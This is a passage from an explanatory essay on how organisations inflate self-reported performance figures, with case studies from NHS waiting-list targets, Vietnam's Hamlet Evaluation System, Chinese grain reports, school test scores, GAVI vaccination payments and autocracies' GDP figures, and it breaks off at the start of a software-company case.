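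Score inflation becomes harder to stop over time. A new manager who arrives in the fifth year and reports the true score of 60 will seem to have lost 10 points since the previous year's reported 70, although the organisation has never done better. The manager who makes the first honest report will probably take the blame for the apparent drop.

### England's waiting-list target of March 2026

England's National Health Service (NHS) recently faced a deadline of this kind. Its main measure of planned hospital care counts pathways, each running from a referral to the start of treatment under a consultant. A patient waiting for two treatments has two pathways. The official standard is that at least 92% of open pathways should be no more than 18 weeks old, but the NHS has not met it for over a decade. The Health Foundation's *Progress* (2026) lists five interim targets that NHS England, which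 runs the service, set for March 2026, the last month of the financial year. The main target was 65% within 18 weeks. It rises to 70% in March 2027 and 92% in March 2029, according to the BMA's *NHS backlog data analysis*.

The March figure was 65.3%, up from 59.8% a year earlier. Much of the rise came between January and March, when the share grew by 3.8 percentage points, compared with less than 1 point in the same months of 2025, according to the Health Foundation. The Nuffield Trust's *Welcome news for Streeting as NHS target hit* (2026) reported that 70% of the progress since April 2025 came in the final two months. In 2025 the Health Foundation had projected that the NHS would fall short of the target, at 63.4% (quoted in Healthcare Management's *Government projected to fall 'just short' on key NHS pledge*).

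Hospitals rushing to meet a deadline can treat more patients. The government added £120 million of short-term funding in the closing months, and hospitals often run extra evening and weekend clinics during such a rush. NHS England's *"Huge moment" as the health service hits 18-week target* (2026) reports that 506,000 more people started treatment or completed care than in the previous year. "Completing care" includes patients who declined treatment and patients whose doctors decided against it, but an increase of that size is hard to explain without more work by hospitals.

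Judging by the cancer figures, a push in March may be an annual habit. In March 2026, 79.4% of patients with a suspected cancer got a diagnosis or an all-clear within 28 days, compared with an average of 76.3% for the whole financial year. A year earlier, the March figure was 79.0% and the average was 76.4%. March was about 3 points above the yearly average both times, and the yearly average did not improve. Some of this gap could be seasonal, and the Health Foundation warns that short-term changes affect the measure.

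### Removals from the list

The dispute over the 65% target is about pathways that left the list with no recorded treatment. Hospitals regularly validate their lists, which means checking for and removing entries that should not be there, such as duplicates and those of patients who have died or already been treated. In 2025–26 the government paid hospitals to do more of this. *Repeated parliamentary attempts to obtain information on NHS waiting-list validation and removals* (2026), a record of official answers that the Conservative MP Stuart Andrew sent to the statistics regulator, puts the payment at £33 for each extra "clock stop", the event that ends a pathway. Paul, in *NHS 'removing patients from waiting lists'*, wrote that hospitals received this for every patient they removed through validation, but the payment covered only clock stops above an agreed baseline.

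The payments totalled £32.5 million over the year. At £33 each, that would cover almost a million extra clock stops, though the government has not said that it paid the whole sum at that rate. It says it does not hold figures on how many pathways were removed through validation. Its only estimate is that about 250,000 more were removed between April and June 2025 than in the same period a year earlier.

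Without a count, analysts rely on a figure that they can work out from the published totals. NHS England's *Derived unreported removals* (2026) defines it as

unreported removals = list at start + new pathways − completed pathways − list at end

Suppose a hospital starts the month with 1,000 pathways, adds 200 and records 170 as completed. It should end with 1,030. If it reports 1,000, then 30 pathways have left the list without being recorded as completed. Validation can cause this, but so can recording a treatment after the monthly data deadline. Validation can also produce completed pathways that are recorded normally, so the number of unreported removals doesn't measure validation.

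A fairly small number of removals could have determined whether the service met its target. About 4.64 million of the 7.11 million pathways in March were within 18 weeks. Putting back roughly 30,000 pathways that had passed 18 weeks would have lowered the share to 65.0%. Unreported removals averaged 244,578 a month in the two years to March 2025, according to the Nuffield Trust's *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down* (2025). But removals had continued on that scale for years while the share hardly moved, and removals raise the share only when the pathways removed are over 18 weeks. Removals could therefore explain the late jump only if they were unusually high or unusually concentrated among long waits.

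Unreported removals do seem to have been high in March. *Elective target hit after spike in 'unreported removals'*, in HSJ, a trade journal for health managers, cites experts who said that a "record" spike drove the "majority of the improvement" that month. An earlier spike is less certain. The Independent's *NHS waiting list falls to lowest level in almost three years* gives about 346,300 such removals in November 2025, up from 264,000 in October. However, *18-weeks recovery stalls as admissions fall*, by the waiting-list analysts Gooroo, judges that November's removals were not particularly high and cautions that the data are poor.

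NHS England defends unreported removals as long-standing and mostly legitimate. They made up 17% of all removals before the pandemic and have made up 14% since 2021. In 2025, at least 73% of them involved some outpatient or inpatient care, compared with at least 87% of completed pathways. Where hospitals had recorded a reason, 49% of the patients had started treatment, almost the same share as among completed pathways.

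This is good evidence that most unreported removals are not fictitious, but weaker evidence that the patients got what they were waiting for, because a single outpatient appointment counts as care. The recorded reasons cover only 113,000 removals, roughly 4% of the year's total, and hospitals that record reasons may keep better lists than those that don't. Most importantly, all of these figures are from before the March 2026 deadline, and an average for 2025 can't show what hospitals removed in that month.

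Even a correct removal can make waiting times appear to improve. Suppose a patient had an operation in January and the hospital noticed in March that she was still on the list. Removing her is legitimate and makes the list more accurate, but the share within 18 weeks rises in March although no one's wait got shorter. The new figure is right, but the earlier ones were too low, so comparing them overstates the improvement.

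Estimates also differ widely on how much removals contributed to the fall in the whole list. In a report described in HSJ's *New research lays bare full impact of "unreported removals" on waiting list*, QualityWatch, a joint project of the Health Foundation and the Nuffield Trust, concluded that most of an earlier reduction did not come from more clinical activity. A Sky News analysis in Vibe 107.6's *Nearly one fifth of improvement to hospital waiting list under Labour* put the non-clinical share at nearly a fifth.

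The choice of baseline can greatly change how much of the fall in a waiting list an analyst attributes to unreported removals. If hospitals add more pathways than they complete, the list would have grown without these removals, so an analyst who counts all of them can attribute the entire fall to them. The estimate will be far smaller if the analyst counts only removals above the usual level. That approach is better for judging what changed because of the target, but it needs an agreed usual level.

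The Office for Statistics Regulation's *NHS England's Referral to Treatment RTT* (2026) found in March that the statistics still met its code of practice, and asked for more information on unreported removals. When Andrew complained in June, the regulator replied that the figures do not clearly separate patients who were treated from those removed by hospitals without treatment. They also do not show which patients later went back on the list. Official guidance requires hospitals to write to each patient they remove and to the patient's family doctor, but the government's answers gave no figures on how often hospitals do this.

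### After the deadline

Moving results forward from later months can explain at most part of the rise in the score. If hospitals had done nothing else, the score should have dropped after March, as sales did at the manufacturers Oyer studied. The Nuffield Trust's *Waiting list progress stalls after NHS 'sprint'* (2026) reported that the improvement stopped in April and the list grew. But by September, six months after March, the share had reached almost 66%, the highest for five years, according to NHS England's *NHS elective performance at 5-year high amid record demand* (2026).

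The September figure is less impressive in absolute numbers. A record number of referrals had joined the list, and each new referral counts as a short wait, which raises the share without anyone being treated. Roberts (2026) reported that the list had grown to 7.38 million pathways, so about 2.5 million were older than 18 weeks, no fewer than in March. The share could also rise if a hospital removed a patient by mistake, the family doctor referred them again, and the wait restarted from zero. An MP asked in November 2025 whether the published figures would show such a patient's full wait, and got no direct answer.

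The King's Fund, another health charity, found that waiting lists outside the headline target grew between July 2024 and February 2026, by 6% for community care and 13% for diagnostic tests. Hospitals may have moved effort towards work that counted towards the target, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts, but rising demand could also have lengthened these lists.

The quota is about to rise much faster than results have. The share within 18 weeks grew by 5.5 points in the year to March 2026, helped by the sprint. Going from 70% in March 2027 to 92% in March 2029 would require a rise of 11 points a year, twice that pace.

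## How inflated reports pass up a chain of command

English hospitals count their own waiting lists, so the managers whom the government judges by the 65% target also supply the figures. Most large organisations work this way, because a head office can't inspect hundreds of branches every month and has to ask each branch manager for a number. Many cases are doubtful, so a manager whose career is at stake can inflate the number without inventing it, by settling most of those cases in the branch's favour.

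The regional manager who receives these numbers could check them, but uncovering an exaggeration takes time, starts a quarrel and makes the region look worse, because the region's result is the total of its branches' results. The manager's superior is in the same position. A false figure can therefore reach the top without anyone agreeing to deceive.

Rivalry adds pressure to inflate reports even where nobody has set a target, because each district's report becomes a target for the others. Suppose five districts each improve by 4 points in a year, and the head of the district with the largest reported gain will get a promotion. Once one head reports 6, the others can't win by reporting their true gain of 4, and must report at least 7 to get ahead.

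### How small exaggerations add up

Suppose a true figure of 100 passes through five levels of an organisation, and each level raises it by 3%. The successive reports are 103, 106.1, 109.3, 112.6 and 115.9, so the final figure is about 16% too high. The error is slightly more than 15% because each level after the first adds 3% to a number that the levels below have already raised.

An auditor who compares any report with the one directly below it will find a gap of 3%, which could be mistaken for rounding. Finding the full 16% requires comparing the top figure with the actual results. If each level had rounded up or down at random, most of the errors would have cancelled out.

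Averaging reports also hides doubt, because the national figure looks precise whether or not the officials share a bias. Suppose 250 officials each grade a district from 1 to 5, and their judgements are typically off by half a grade in either direction. If these errors are independent, the national average will typically be off by only about 0.03 of a grade, because its error shrinks with the square root of the number of raters. If all 250 also lean upwards by 0.2 of a grade, the average will be about 0.2 too high, and adding more raters with the same lean won't correct it.

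### The Hamlet Evaluation System

The United States faced this problem in South Vietnam, where it was helping the government fight communist insurgents known as the Viet Cong. In the Second World War, commanders could track their progress by the ground they had taken. *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009) explains that Vietnam had no front line and that holding ground no longer showed who was winning. Much of the effort went into pacification, which meant bringing the countryside under government control and providing services there.

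President Johnson wanted results from pacification that he could count. At a conference in Honolulu in February 1966, he asked his officials whether their plans were just phrases or they had "coonskins on the wall". He could not learn this from the existing reports. Cooper, Corson and colleagues (1972), in *The American Experience with Pacification in Vietnam*, cite an American official who watched a South Vietnamese regiment move from district to district, staying a few weeks in each. Attacks stopped while the soldiers were there, so the map showed an improvement, but attacks rose again after the regiment left.

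In October 1966 Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, asked the CIA to devise a better system. Its draft had 191 questions for every hamlet. Officials in Saigon thought this was unmanageable and helped shorten the draft, and the Hamlet Evaluation System began in January 1967. Each month, the American adviser in each of roughly 250 districts graded every hamlet in which the government had some control. The average district had about 50 hamlets. Staff at province headquarters reviewed the forms and sent them to Saigon, where a computer compiled them.

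The form had 18 indicators, nine for security and nine for areas of development such as schools, health care and local government. The adviser graded each indicator from E (worst) to A (best). On military incidents, for example, an E meant that armed Viet Cong units were in the hamlet at night and sometimes by day, and an A meant a month with no incidents in or near the hamlet. Saigon converted the letters to numbers from 1 to 5, averaged all 18 with equal weight, and converted the average back to a letter. The descriptions in the table come from an official briefing of July 1969, which Cooper and colleagues reproduce in another volume of their history.

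| Grade | Average score | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 to 5.0 | Adequate security forces, no remaining Viet Cong organisation |
| B | 3.5 to 4.5 | Some threat, with partly effective security forces |
| C | 2.5 to 3.5 | Viet Cong harassment, but residents take part in local government |
| D | 1.5 to 2.5 | Viet Cong less active, but some taxation and terrorism |
| E | 1.0 to 1.5 | Viet Cong effective, with some government control |

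A sixth category covered hamlets that the Viet Cong controlled. Officials called grades A to C "relatively secure" and grades D and E "contested", so an average of 2.5 worked as a pass mark.

Because all 18 indicators counted equally, good schools could offset bad security in a hamlet's overall grade. A hamlet with a D on every security indicator and a B on every development indicator averages 3.0, a C. Cooper and colleagues list this among the system's known faults and add that hamlets graded C were often not secure.

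The choice of summary also affected how much control the government appeared to have. At the start of 1968, the same reports showed it in control of 42% of rural hamlets and 67% of the population. Both figures were correct by the system's rules, but the population figure included everyone in the cities, which officials assumed the government fully controlled. Within weeks, the Viet Cong and North Vietnamese attacked the cities in the Tet offensive.

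### What an adviser could see

In 1967 the Army commissioned an outside contractor, the Simulmatics Corporation, to test the system. *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968) interviewed the advisers in 40 districts and promised them anonymity. Of the 39 who said how many hamlets they visited in a month, 16 reported visiting at least 80% of those outside Viet Cong control. Advisers saw least of the places where a wrong grade was most likely. Only one of the six advisers with 80 or more hamlets reported visiting that share, and only two of the 11 who considered their district's security poor did.

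Advisers also couldn't answer every question on the form by visiting a hamlet. To find out whether armed men had come through the night before, for example, they had to ask someone. Three-quarters of the advisers named the Vietnamese district chief as a source, and in 70% of districts advisers said that, apart from their own observation, they had only Vietnamese sources. The district chief was an official of the government whose progress the grades measured. Two of the 40 advisers said a district chief had pressed them over particular hamlets, both times without success.

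The paperwork took an average of 12.3 hours a month, on top of collecting the information. In a district of 50 hamlets, that is about 15 minutes per hamlet. The quickest adviser finished his whole district in 45 minutes. Advisers also had to state how confident they were in their ratings, which could have conveyed some of their doubt to Saigon, but 27 of the 40 thought these confidence levels had little or no value.

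### The 1968 reliability study

To check the advisers' grades, Pool and colleagues sent teams of students from Saigon University to 106 hamlets in 28 of the districts, starting in August 1967. The students interviewed 543 residents and 66 hamlet officials, whom the study calls hamlet chiefs. The researchers converted each group's answers into a set of grades on the same scale. Analysts on the team then made a third set by weighing the residents' answers against the chiefs'. The table shows how closely each set correlated with the advisers' grades. A correlation of 1 means that two sets rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 means that they were unrelated.

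| Compared with advisers' grades | All indicators | Security | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlet chiefs | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Analysts | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Residents | 0.07 | Too little information | Too little information |

Pool and colleagues concluded that the system was "basically sound" from the national level down to the district level, and reasonably reliable for trends in security. They relied partly on how often two grades fell within one letter of each other, a loose standard on a five-letter scale. Advisers and residents agreed to within one letter in 68.9% of hamlets, but chance alone would have produced 66.8%.

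The low correlations may also make the advisers look worse than they were. The comparison grades came from a handful of interviews in each hamlet, so they also contained plenty of error. The interviewers couldn't safely enter the worst hamlets, and leaving out one end of a scale usually lowers a correlation. Nobody had a true measure of pacification to compare with the grades, so Pool and colleagues described their work as a test of reliability, meaning whether different observers agree.

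The study also checked whether advisers were inflating their ratings. In seven of the 28 districts, the adviser's average was more than a full letter grade above the analysts', and in only one was it more than a letter grade below. Nearly all of this optimism was about development. On security, advisers were no more optimistic than the other observers, and perhaps slightly less. The study concluded that advisers were not inflating their ratings.

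The pattern of optimism partly supports that verdict. Six of the 12 advisers without training in Vietnamese rated more than a letter higher than the analysts did, compared with one of the 16 who had training. None of the nine advisers with a civilian colleague in the district rated that far above the analysts, compared with seven of the 19 without one. Career pressure would presumably have affected all of them, so these differences suggest that many optimists knew too little about village life. The samples are small, though, and advisers who had been in a district for more than three months tended to be more optimistic than newcomers. They may have known the district better, or had more of their own work to defend.

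An adviser had a possible motive to exaggerate, because the officer at province headquarters who reviewed his grades also wrote his performance report. Everyone Pool and colleagues interviewed at that level denied judging advisers by whether their grades rose or fell, and only one adviser in 40 said that thoughts of his superior affected his grades. People rarely admit to such things, even anonymously, but these answers are easier to believe because the score was hardly a target yet. In 1967, few senior officers paid the system much attention, and only four of the 18 provinces gave it definite emphasis.

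Pool and colleagues expected this to change. They warned that if senior officers stressed the reports more, their subordinates might hear "a call to show progress rather than reality". They advised the Army to reward candour and to let advisers change grades without having to justify themselves to the province.

They also proposed that an adviser add an asterisk when he lowered a grade only because his view of the hamlet had changed. Officials in Saigon would then not mistake the correction for a real decline.

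### The Accelerated Pacification Campaign

The Tet offensive of early 1968 drove the government out of much of the countryside. Its share of the population fell from 67% in January to 59% in February, then recovered to 67% by autumn. The Americans then pressed the South Vietnamese to carry out the three-month Accelerated Pacification Campaign, from 1 November 1968 to 31 January 1969.

The campaign turned the hamlet grades into quotas. According to Cooper and colleagues, its main objective was to raise 1,335 hamlets that were contested or under Viet Cong control to a C or better. Each of the four military regions had its own target, from 202 in the north to 567 in the Mekong Delta. The agency that had urged the South Vietnamese to adopt the campaign also ran the grading system, so it was grading the results of its own idea, much as AI laboratories do when they test their own models. The campaign's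 three-month length also favoured altering reports over slower ways of raising a grade.

By the end, 79% of the target hamlets were graded C or better. In January 1969, 79.2% of the population lived in hamlets graded A to C, up 9.4 points in three months from the 69.8% implied by the other categories in the October report.

A little leniency could have moved a hamlet from failing to passing. Suppose a hamlet's 18 indicators add up to 43 points, an average of 2.39, which is a D. If the adviser raises three of them by one letter each, the average becomes 2.56 and the hamlet passes. A real improvement of the same size would produce the same final grade.

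There is no direct evidence that advisers raised grades to meet the quota. Cooper and colleagues' account of the campaign records no case of this and no order to do it. It does show that some results met an objective as worded more than they served its purpose. The campaign was meant to restore local government, and by its end 1,274 of the 1,335 target hamlets had officials. But in 730 of those hamlets the officials were appointed rather than elected, and many of the officials were former office-holders who had been living elsewhere and apparently returned to take up the posts.

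The reported failures are evidence against wholesale falsification. About 280 target hamlets did not reach a C, although their advisers could easily have given them one. The campaign also reported arming 170,000 members of village self-defence groups when the goal was 200,000, and capturing, killing or otherwise removing 7,000 members of the Viet Cong's underground organisation when the goal was 9,000. People making up their results would probably have reported meeting these goals. The February 1969 report also showed some decline after a fairly light enemy offensive. This evidence does not rule out milder exaggeration in doubtful cases.

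Two simple tests could have settled more. One would compare the target hamlets with similar ones outside the campaign, since some hamlets with unusually low grades would have recovered anyway. The other would check whether grades bunched just above 2.5, as Dee and colleagues did with New York's exam marks.

### How much of the gain was real

The government had good reasons to be doing better by the winter of 1968. The Viet Cong had suffered heavy losses in that year's offensives. Earlier programmes had concentrated on areas that were already fairly safe, but the new campaign kept a platoon of local troops in each target hamlet, which made it harder for insurgents to enter. Most official assessments nevertheless attributed the success mainly to the opposition's weakness. If they were right, the improvement was real but easy to reverse, and it owed less to the campaign than the timing suggests.

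Tho (1980), in *Pacification*, agrees that the government made remarkable progress once the enemy's main units had withdrawn to their border bases. He was a South Vietnamese general who helped plan the programme, so he was not a neutral witness. But he cites a communist document, captured in 1971, whose writers had no reason to flatter the Saigon government and admitted that losing the countryside would eventually make victory impossible.

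After the campaign, the plan for 1969 raised the quota to 90% of the population living in hamlets graded A to C by the end of the year. Its first phase was to raise another 1,835 hamlets to a C. President Thieu complained that it began slowly because the previous campaign had pushed everyone so hard that they needed a rest. This resembles the storming in Soviet factories, and it suggests that at least part of the earlier rise in grades came from real effort. In July, Thieu brought the deadline forward to the end of October. A new goal required 50% of the population to be in hamlets graded A or B, which made it less useful to push every doubtful hamlet just into C.

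The November report showed both goals met, with 92.5% of the population in grades A to C. The figure for the rural population alone was 89.3%, so the government passed the 90% mark only because the total included city residents, even though pacification was mainly about the countryside.

Movement between the countryside and the cities could also change the national figure. Suppose 60 of every 100 people live in the countryside, 42 of them in secure hamlets, and the other 40 live in cities that count as secure. The national figure is then 82%. If ten villagers flee from insecure hamlets to the cities, it rises to 92%, although no hamlet has become safer. Cooper and colleagues describe the war driving many people into the cities during the 1960s. The flow may have reversed in 1969, when the official number of refugees fell by more than half as the government encouraged them to go home.

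Robert Komer, who had run the American side of pacification until 1968, later defended the system. He argued that its critics were really objecting to how officials used its total scores "in simplistic fashion to advance the notion of 'progress'", and he conceded that there was much to this criticism. The record partly supports him. The grades fell when the Tet offensive struck, so bad news could reach Saigon. Pool and colleagues also pointed out that if advisers were consistently optimistic, the trend in their grades would still be accurate. A quota, however, gives advisers a reason to become more optimistic as the deadline approaches.

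Komer had also checked the grades through a group that reported directly to him. It sent Vietnamese teams to regrade selected districts and surveyed residents to see whether their views matched the official ratings. According to Cooper and colleagues, the group's work became more routine after Komer left in mid-1968. So the independent check weakened a few months before the first quotas gave advisers a reason to inflate grades.

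### The 1970 redesign

A new version of the system, HES-70, replaced the old one in January 1970 after the two had run side by side for six months. Advisers now answered more factual questions about each hamlet and village, such as what kind of attack had taken place, instead of choosing letter grades. Staff in Saigon then calculated the grades statistically. From January 1971, a glossary defined vague words such as "regularly" (three times a week or more) and "sporadically" (one to three times a month).

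The design was meant to keep advisers from working out how their answers affected the grade. An adviser who thought a hamlet deserved a C could no longer simply give it one, and Cooper and colleagues judged that this part of the design worked. It also reduced differences between lenient and strict advisers and gave inspectors specific facts to check.

The new method, HES-70, protected the scoring of advisers' answers much better than it protected the accuracy of those answers. Advisers could still give false answers, and they did not need the scoring formula to know that reporting fewer attacks would help a hamlet's grade. Those who depended on the district chief for information still did, and a computer in Saigon could not detect unreported attacks.

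Secrecy also made it harder for advisers to decide what to put right, because an adviser who saw a hamlet's grade fall was not supposed to know which answers had caused it. The questions left less room for what an experienced adviser knew about a place but could not express as a count. Cooper and colleagues recommended keeping factual scoring but adding written judgements by qualified observers and separate intelligence on the enemy. They also urged senior officials to make sparing use of totals from which vital qualifications had been "summarized out".

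### Grain reports in the Great Leap Forward

Inflated reports in China misled their readers, as inflated hamlet grades did, and also led the state to take more food from the people they described. During the Great Leap Forward, the campaign for rapid economic growth that began in 1958, local officials competed to report record harvests, and their figures passed up through communes, counties and provinces to Beijing. The state bought grain from the villages at fixed prices and based the amounts it demanded partly on these reports.

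Suppose a village harvests 100 tonnes of grain and the state takes 30% of the reported harvest. An honest report leaves the village with 70 tonnes. If five levels of officials each add 3% to the figure, the state takes almost 35 tonnes and leaves 65. If the reported harvest is double the real one, the state takes 60 and leaves 40. Having to deliver the extra grain should have discouraged officials from exaggerating, but the villagers bore most of the loss. Each delivery also made the false figure more believable in Beijing. Millions of people died in the famine that followed.

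Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, found that grain procurement was more excessive in provinces led by alternate members of the Communist Party's Central Committee than in those led by full members. Alternates ranked one step below full members, so they had the most obvious promotion still to win. Kung and Chen measured the grain taken, not exaggeration in the reports, but their result fits the idea that ambition made officials more willing to please their superiors at the villagers' expense.

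## How a second measure reveals inflation

In 1958, planners in Beijing judged officials by harvest figures that the officials themselves reported. Independent teams could have weighed the grain in a few hundred villages, and the planners could have compared those weights with the reported figures. A second measure like this tracks the same condition as the targeted metric, but nobody is rewarded for raising it, so it should rise only when the condition improves. It can also detect inflation that affects all scores alike, which the bunching method misses.

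### The share that does not carry over

Researchers compare the gain on the targeted metric with the gain on the second measure over the same period. Two tests rarely use the same scale, so the researchers express both gains in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely pupils' scores vary. A gain of 0.40 standard deviations would lift an average pupil from the middle of the earlier year's results to about the 66th percentile. The comparison then gives

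share not carried over = 1 − (gain on second measure / gain on targeted metric)

If pupils gain 0.40 on a test that brings their school money and 0.10 on one that doesn't, 75% of the first gain (1 − 0.10/0.40) does not carry over to the second test.

When the two tests cover different content, that 75% is an upper bound on inflation. Suppose the rewarded test is entirely about fractions, and fractions make up only a quarter of the second test. Teachers teach fractions thoroughly, and the pupils' gain of 0.40 is real. Their gain on the second test might be only 0.10, because most of its questions cover topics on which they made no progress. The formula gives 75% again, although there has been no inflation. The figure gets closer to the true amount of inflation as the tests' content becomes more similar.

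The upper bound also holds only if the second measure is not inflated. If schools keep weak pupils away from both tests, both gains will be too large and the formula can understate inflation. Chance errors also affect the estimate, especially when the targeted gain is small. With a targeted gain of 0.05, an error of 0.03 in the second gain changes the estimate by 60 percentage points.

Pupils may also try less hard on a test that doesn't count. If they do so equally in both years, the gain is unaffected. But a researcher who gives the second test only once can mistake low effort for inflation.

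### An old test given again

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, dealt directly with the problem of effort. They studied third-grade pupils, aged about eight or nine, in a large, poor American city district that published each school's results and treated them as important. The district used a commercial test, which the researchers called Test C, until 1986, and then switched to another, Test B. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 pupils in 36 schools, where teachers no longer had any reason to prepare pupils for it.

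The scores are in grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 is average for the spring of third grade, and each 0.1 is one month of schooling.

| Year | Test | Median school's mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Test C, last year of official use | 4.25 |
| 1987 | Test B, first year of official use | 3.7 |
| 1990 | Test B, fourth year of official use | 4.3 |
| 1990 | Test C, given by the researchers | 3.83 |

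In 1990, pupils were four months behind the pupils of 1986 on the old test, Test C, although the official results on Test B suggested that the schools had recovered from the change of test and were doing as well as ever. The gap between the two 1990 results was wider than it appears in the table, because the publisher had set the standards for Test C seven years before those for Test B. With newer standards, the Test C score falls to 3.7, about six months below the Test B score. The adjusted score also equals the first official Test B score, from 1987, which suggests that pupils knew little more mathematics in 1990 than in 1987, although comparing two different tests is imprecise.

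To check whether pupils had not tried, Koretz and colleagues gave about 135 of them another version of Test B, with different questions, a few weeks after the official one. This version didn't count either, but the scores were within one month of schooling of the official results. Practice on the first version could have hidden a small loss of effort. The similar scores also suggest that teachers were not drilling the exact questions and had more likely concentrated on the topics and question styles that Test B used every year.

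The reading evidence was mixed. Scores on Test C fell by four months between 1986 and 1990, but in 1990 the median school did about equally well on Tests B and C. Its reading score on Test B had risen by only one month since 1987, so there was little gain that could have been inflated.

Changes in the pupil population don't explain the overall decline, because the average share of minority pupils barely changed. *Source of Lake Wobegon* objects that this research comes from one unidentified district and unidentified tests, so nobody else can check it. Koretz and colleagues had promised confidentiality because districts saw the study as a political risk, and one district withdrew weeks before the testing.

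### Texas and the national assessment

*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) applied the method to a whole state. Pupils in Texas had to pass the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills to finish high school, and their scores also affected the evaluation of teachers and head teachers. Scores rose so quickly in the 1990s that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". The paper compared these scores with results from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test that samples pupils across the country and has no consequences for them or their schools.

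The gains are compared in standard deviations rather than pass rates, partly because a pass can be harder to earn on one test than on another. In fourth-grade reading between 1994 and 1998, white pupils gained 0.31 standard deviations on the state test and 0.13 on the national one, so 58% of the gain did not carry over. Black and Hispanic pupils gained more on the state test than white pupils did, up to 0.49 for one of the two groups. Minority pupils as a whole gained 0.15 on the national test, so up to about 69% of the state gain did not carry over.

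Some of the Texas improvement also appeared on the second measure. Fourth-graders gained between 0.25 and 0.43 in mathematics on the national test from 1992 to 1996, well above the national gain. The state test showed a much larger gain, but that gain was measured from 1994 to 1998, so the two periods only partly overlap. In fourth-grade reading and eighth-grade mathematics, Texas improved on the national test by roughly as much as other states.

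The two tests also differed on the gap between white and black pupils, which was large and grew slightly on the national test but shrank on the state test, whose scores were rewarded. By 1998 the gap on the state test was about half as wide as on the national one. A state official who relied on the state test would have wrongly concluded that the schools were narrowing the gap.

Klein and colleagues did not compare the content of the tests question by question, so some of the difference in gains could reflect skills that Texas taught and the national test left out. Two other problems made the difference look smaller. Some pupils got nearly every question on the state test right and had little room to improve, which held down the state gain. Texas also excluded more pupils with disabilities from the national test over time, which probably inflated the national gain.

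Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the state test. Schools that did well on one of these three tests usually did well on the others, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.88. Correlations with the schools' state test results were only −0.07 to 0.21, so a school's state results barely predicted its results on the other three. The schools were not a representative sample, and Klein and colleagues were reluctant to generalise.

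RAND, the research organisation where Klein and colleagues worked, had praised Texas in another report for its results on the national test. The two reports, which Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes as seemingly contradictory, addressed different questions. Texas pupils could be ahead of similar pupils in other states even if the state test overstated how fast they were improving.

### Vaccinations and household surveys

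In the Texas study, nobody could be sure that the two tests measured the same thing. Vaccination is simpler to measure, because a child either has had three doses of a vaccine or hasn't. GAVI, an international alliance that finances vaccination in poorer countries, paid governments $20 for each additional child they reported as having had all three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (Lim et al., 2008) compared the official reports with household surveys, in which interviewers ask caregivers about children's vaccinations.

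In the 51 countries that received the payments, governments reported 13.9 million additional vaccinated children up to 2006. The surveys implied 7.4 million (uncertainty range 5.7 to 9.2 million). Both figures count children, so the formula works without standard deviations. The share not carried over is 47%, or between 34% and 59% across the uncertainty range. GAVI had paid out $290 million, but based on the survey figures it should have paid about $150 million.

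When GAVI began in 1999, official coverage worldwide was 81% and the survey estimate was 69%, according to IHME, the institute that carried out the research. Because this 12-point gap existed before there were any payments, a gap alone does not show that payments caused it. Lim and colleagues therefore tested whether the gap within a country was larger when the country was receiving payments, and found that it was significantly larger, after allowing for changes common to all countries.

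Six countries overstated their increase in childhood immunization about fourfold and ten others reported more than double the true increase, but eight reported smaller increases than the surveys found. A government that wanted more money would not have undercounted, so poor records must explain some of the errors. Lim, quoted in the University of Washington's *Global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate* (2008), said possible causes included incomplete recording in health centres and pressure on health workers to meet their supervisors' targets.

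HealthDay's *Independent Audit of Global Child Immunizations Urged* reported that David Bishai, a public health researcher who wrote a commentary on the study, called the pattern "suggestive, but not conclusive". According to GAVI, the World Health Organization and UNICEF stood by their own coverage estimates, which combine official reports with surveys and vaccine supply data. Surveys have errors too, because a parent may not remember how many doses a child has had.

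The comparison most clearly shows the danger of paying governments according to their own reports. The study is weak evidence against paying for results in general, though the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, warned that readers might take it that way. Even by the survey figures, 7.4 million more children were vaccinated. GAVI could have kept the $20 payment and based it on surveys.

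### Economic growth and night-time light

Governments also report their own economic growth, and some punish officials for unwelcome numbers. The Soviet Union executed the civil servants in charge of its 1937 census because their findings were unsatisfactory. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) looked for exaggeration by comparing reported growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces, with the brightness of the country's lights at night. Satellites record the light, and governments can do little to falsify it.

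Light and GDP are measured in different units, so Martinez compared countries instead of subtracting one measure from the other. As an invented example, suppose a 10% increase in light goes with 3% growth in reported GDP in democracies and 4% in autocracies. Either real output grows more in autocracies for the same increase in light, or autocracies exaggerate their growth.

Using data from 184 countries for 1992 to 2013, Martinez estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%. A summary from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago gives the example of a government that reports true growth of 2% as 2.7%. By the formula, about 26% of that reported growth does not carry over. After ten years at these rates, the official economy would be about 7% larger than the real one.

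The difference between autocracies and democracies remained after Martinez controlled for many other differences between countries. In an early draft, he listed the structure of the economy, the spread of electricity and the quality of statistical offices among the explanations he had tested. The gap was larger when governments had more to gain from a good number, such as in years of low growth and before elections, and this timing is harder to explain without exaggeration.

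The 35% figure is an average across autocracies, so it cannot show that a particular country exaggerated its growth in a particular year. It is also measured relative to democracies. If they overstate their growth too, autocracies exaggerate by more than 35%.

### A company that ordered twice as much code

A case from 2025 shows how hard it can be to find a good second measure. In June, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The metric was the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a set of changes to a program that a developer submits for review, and merging adds those changes to the company's shared code. A developer could easily game this metric by splitting one large change into several small ones.

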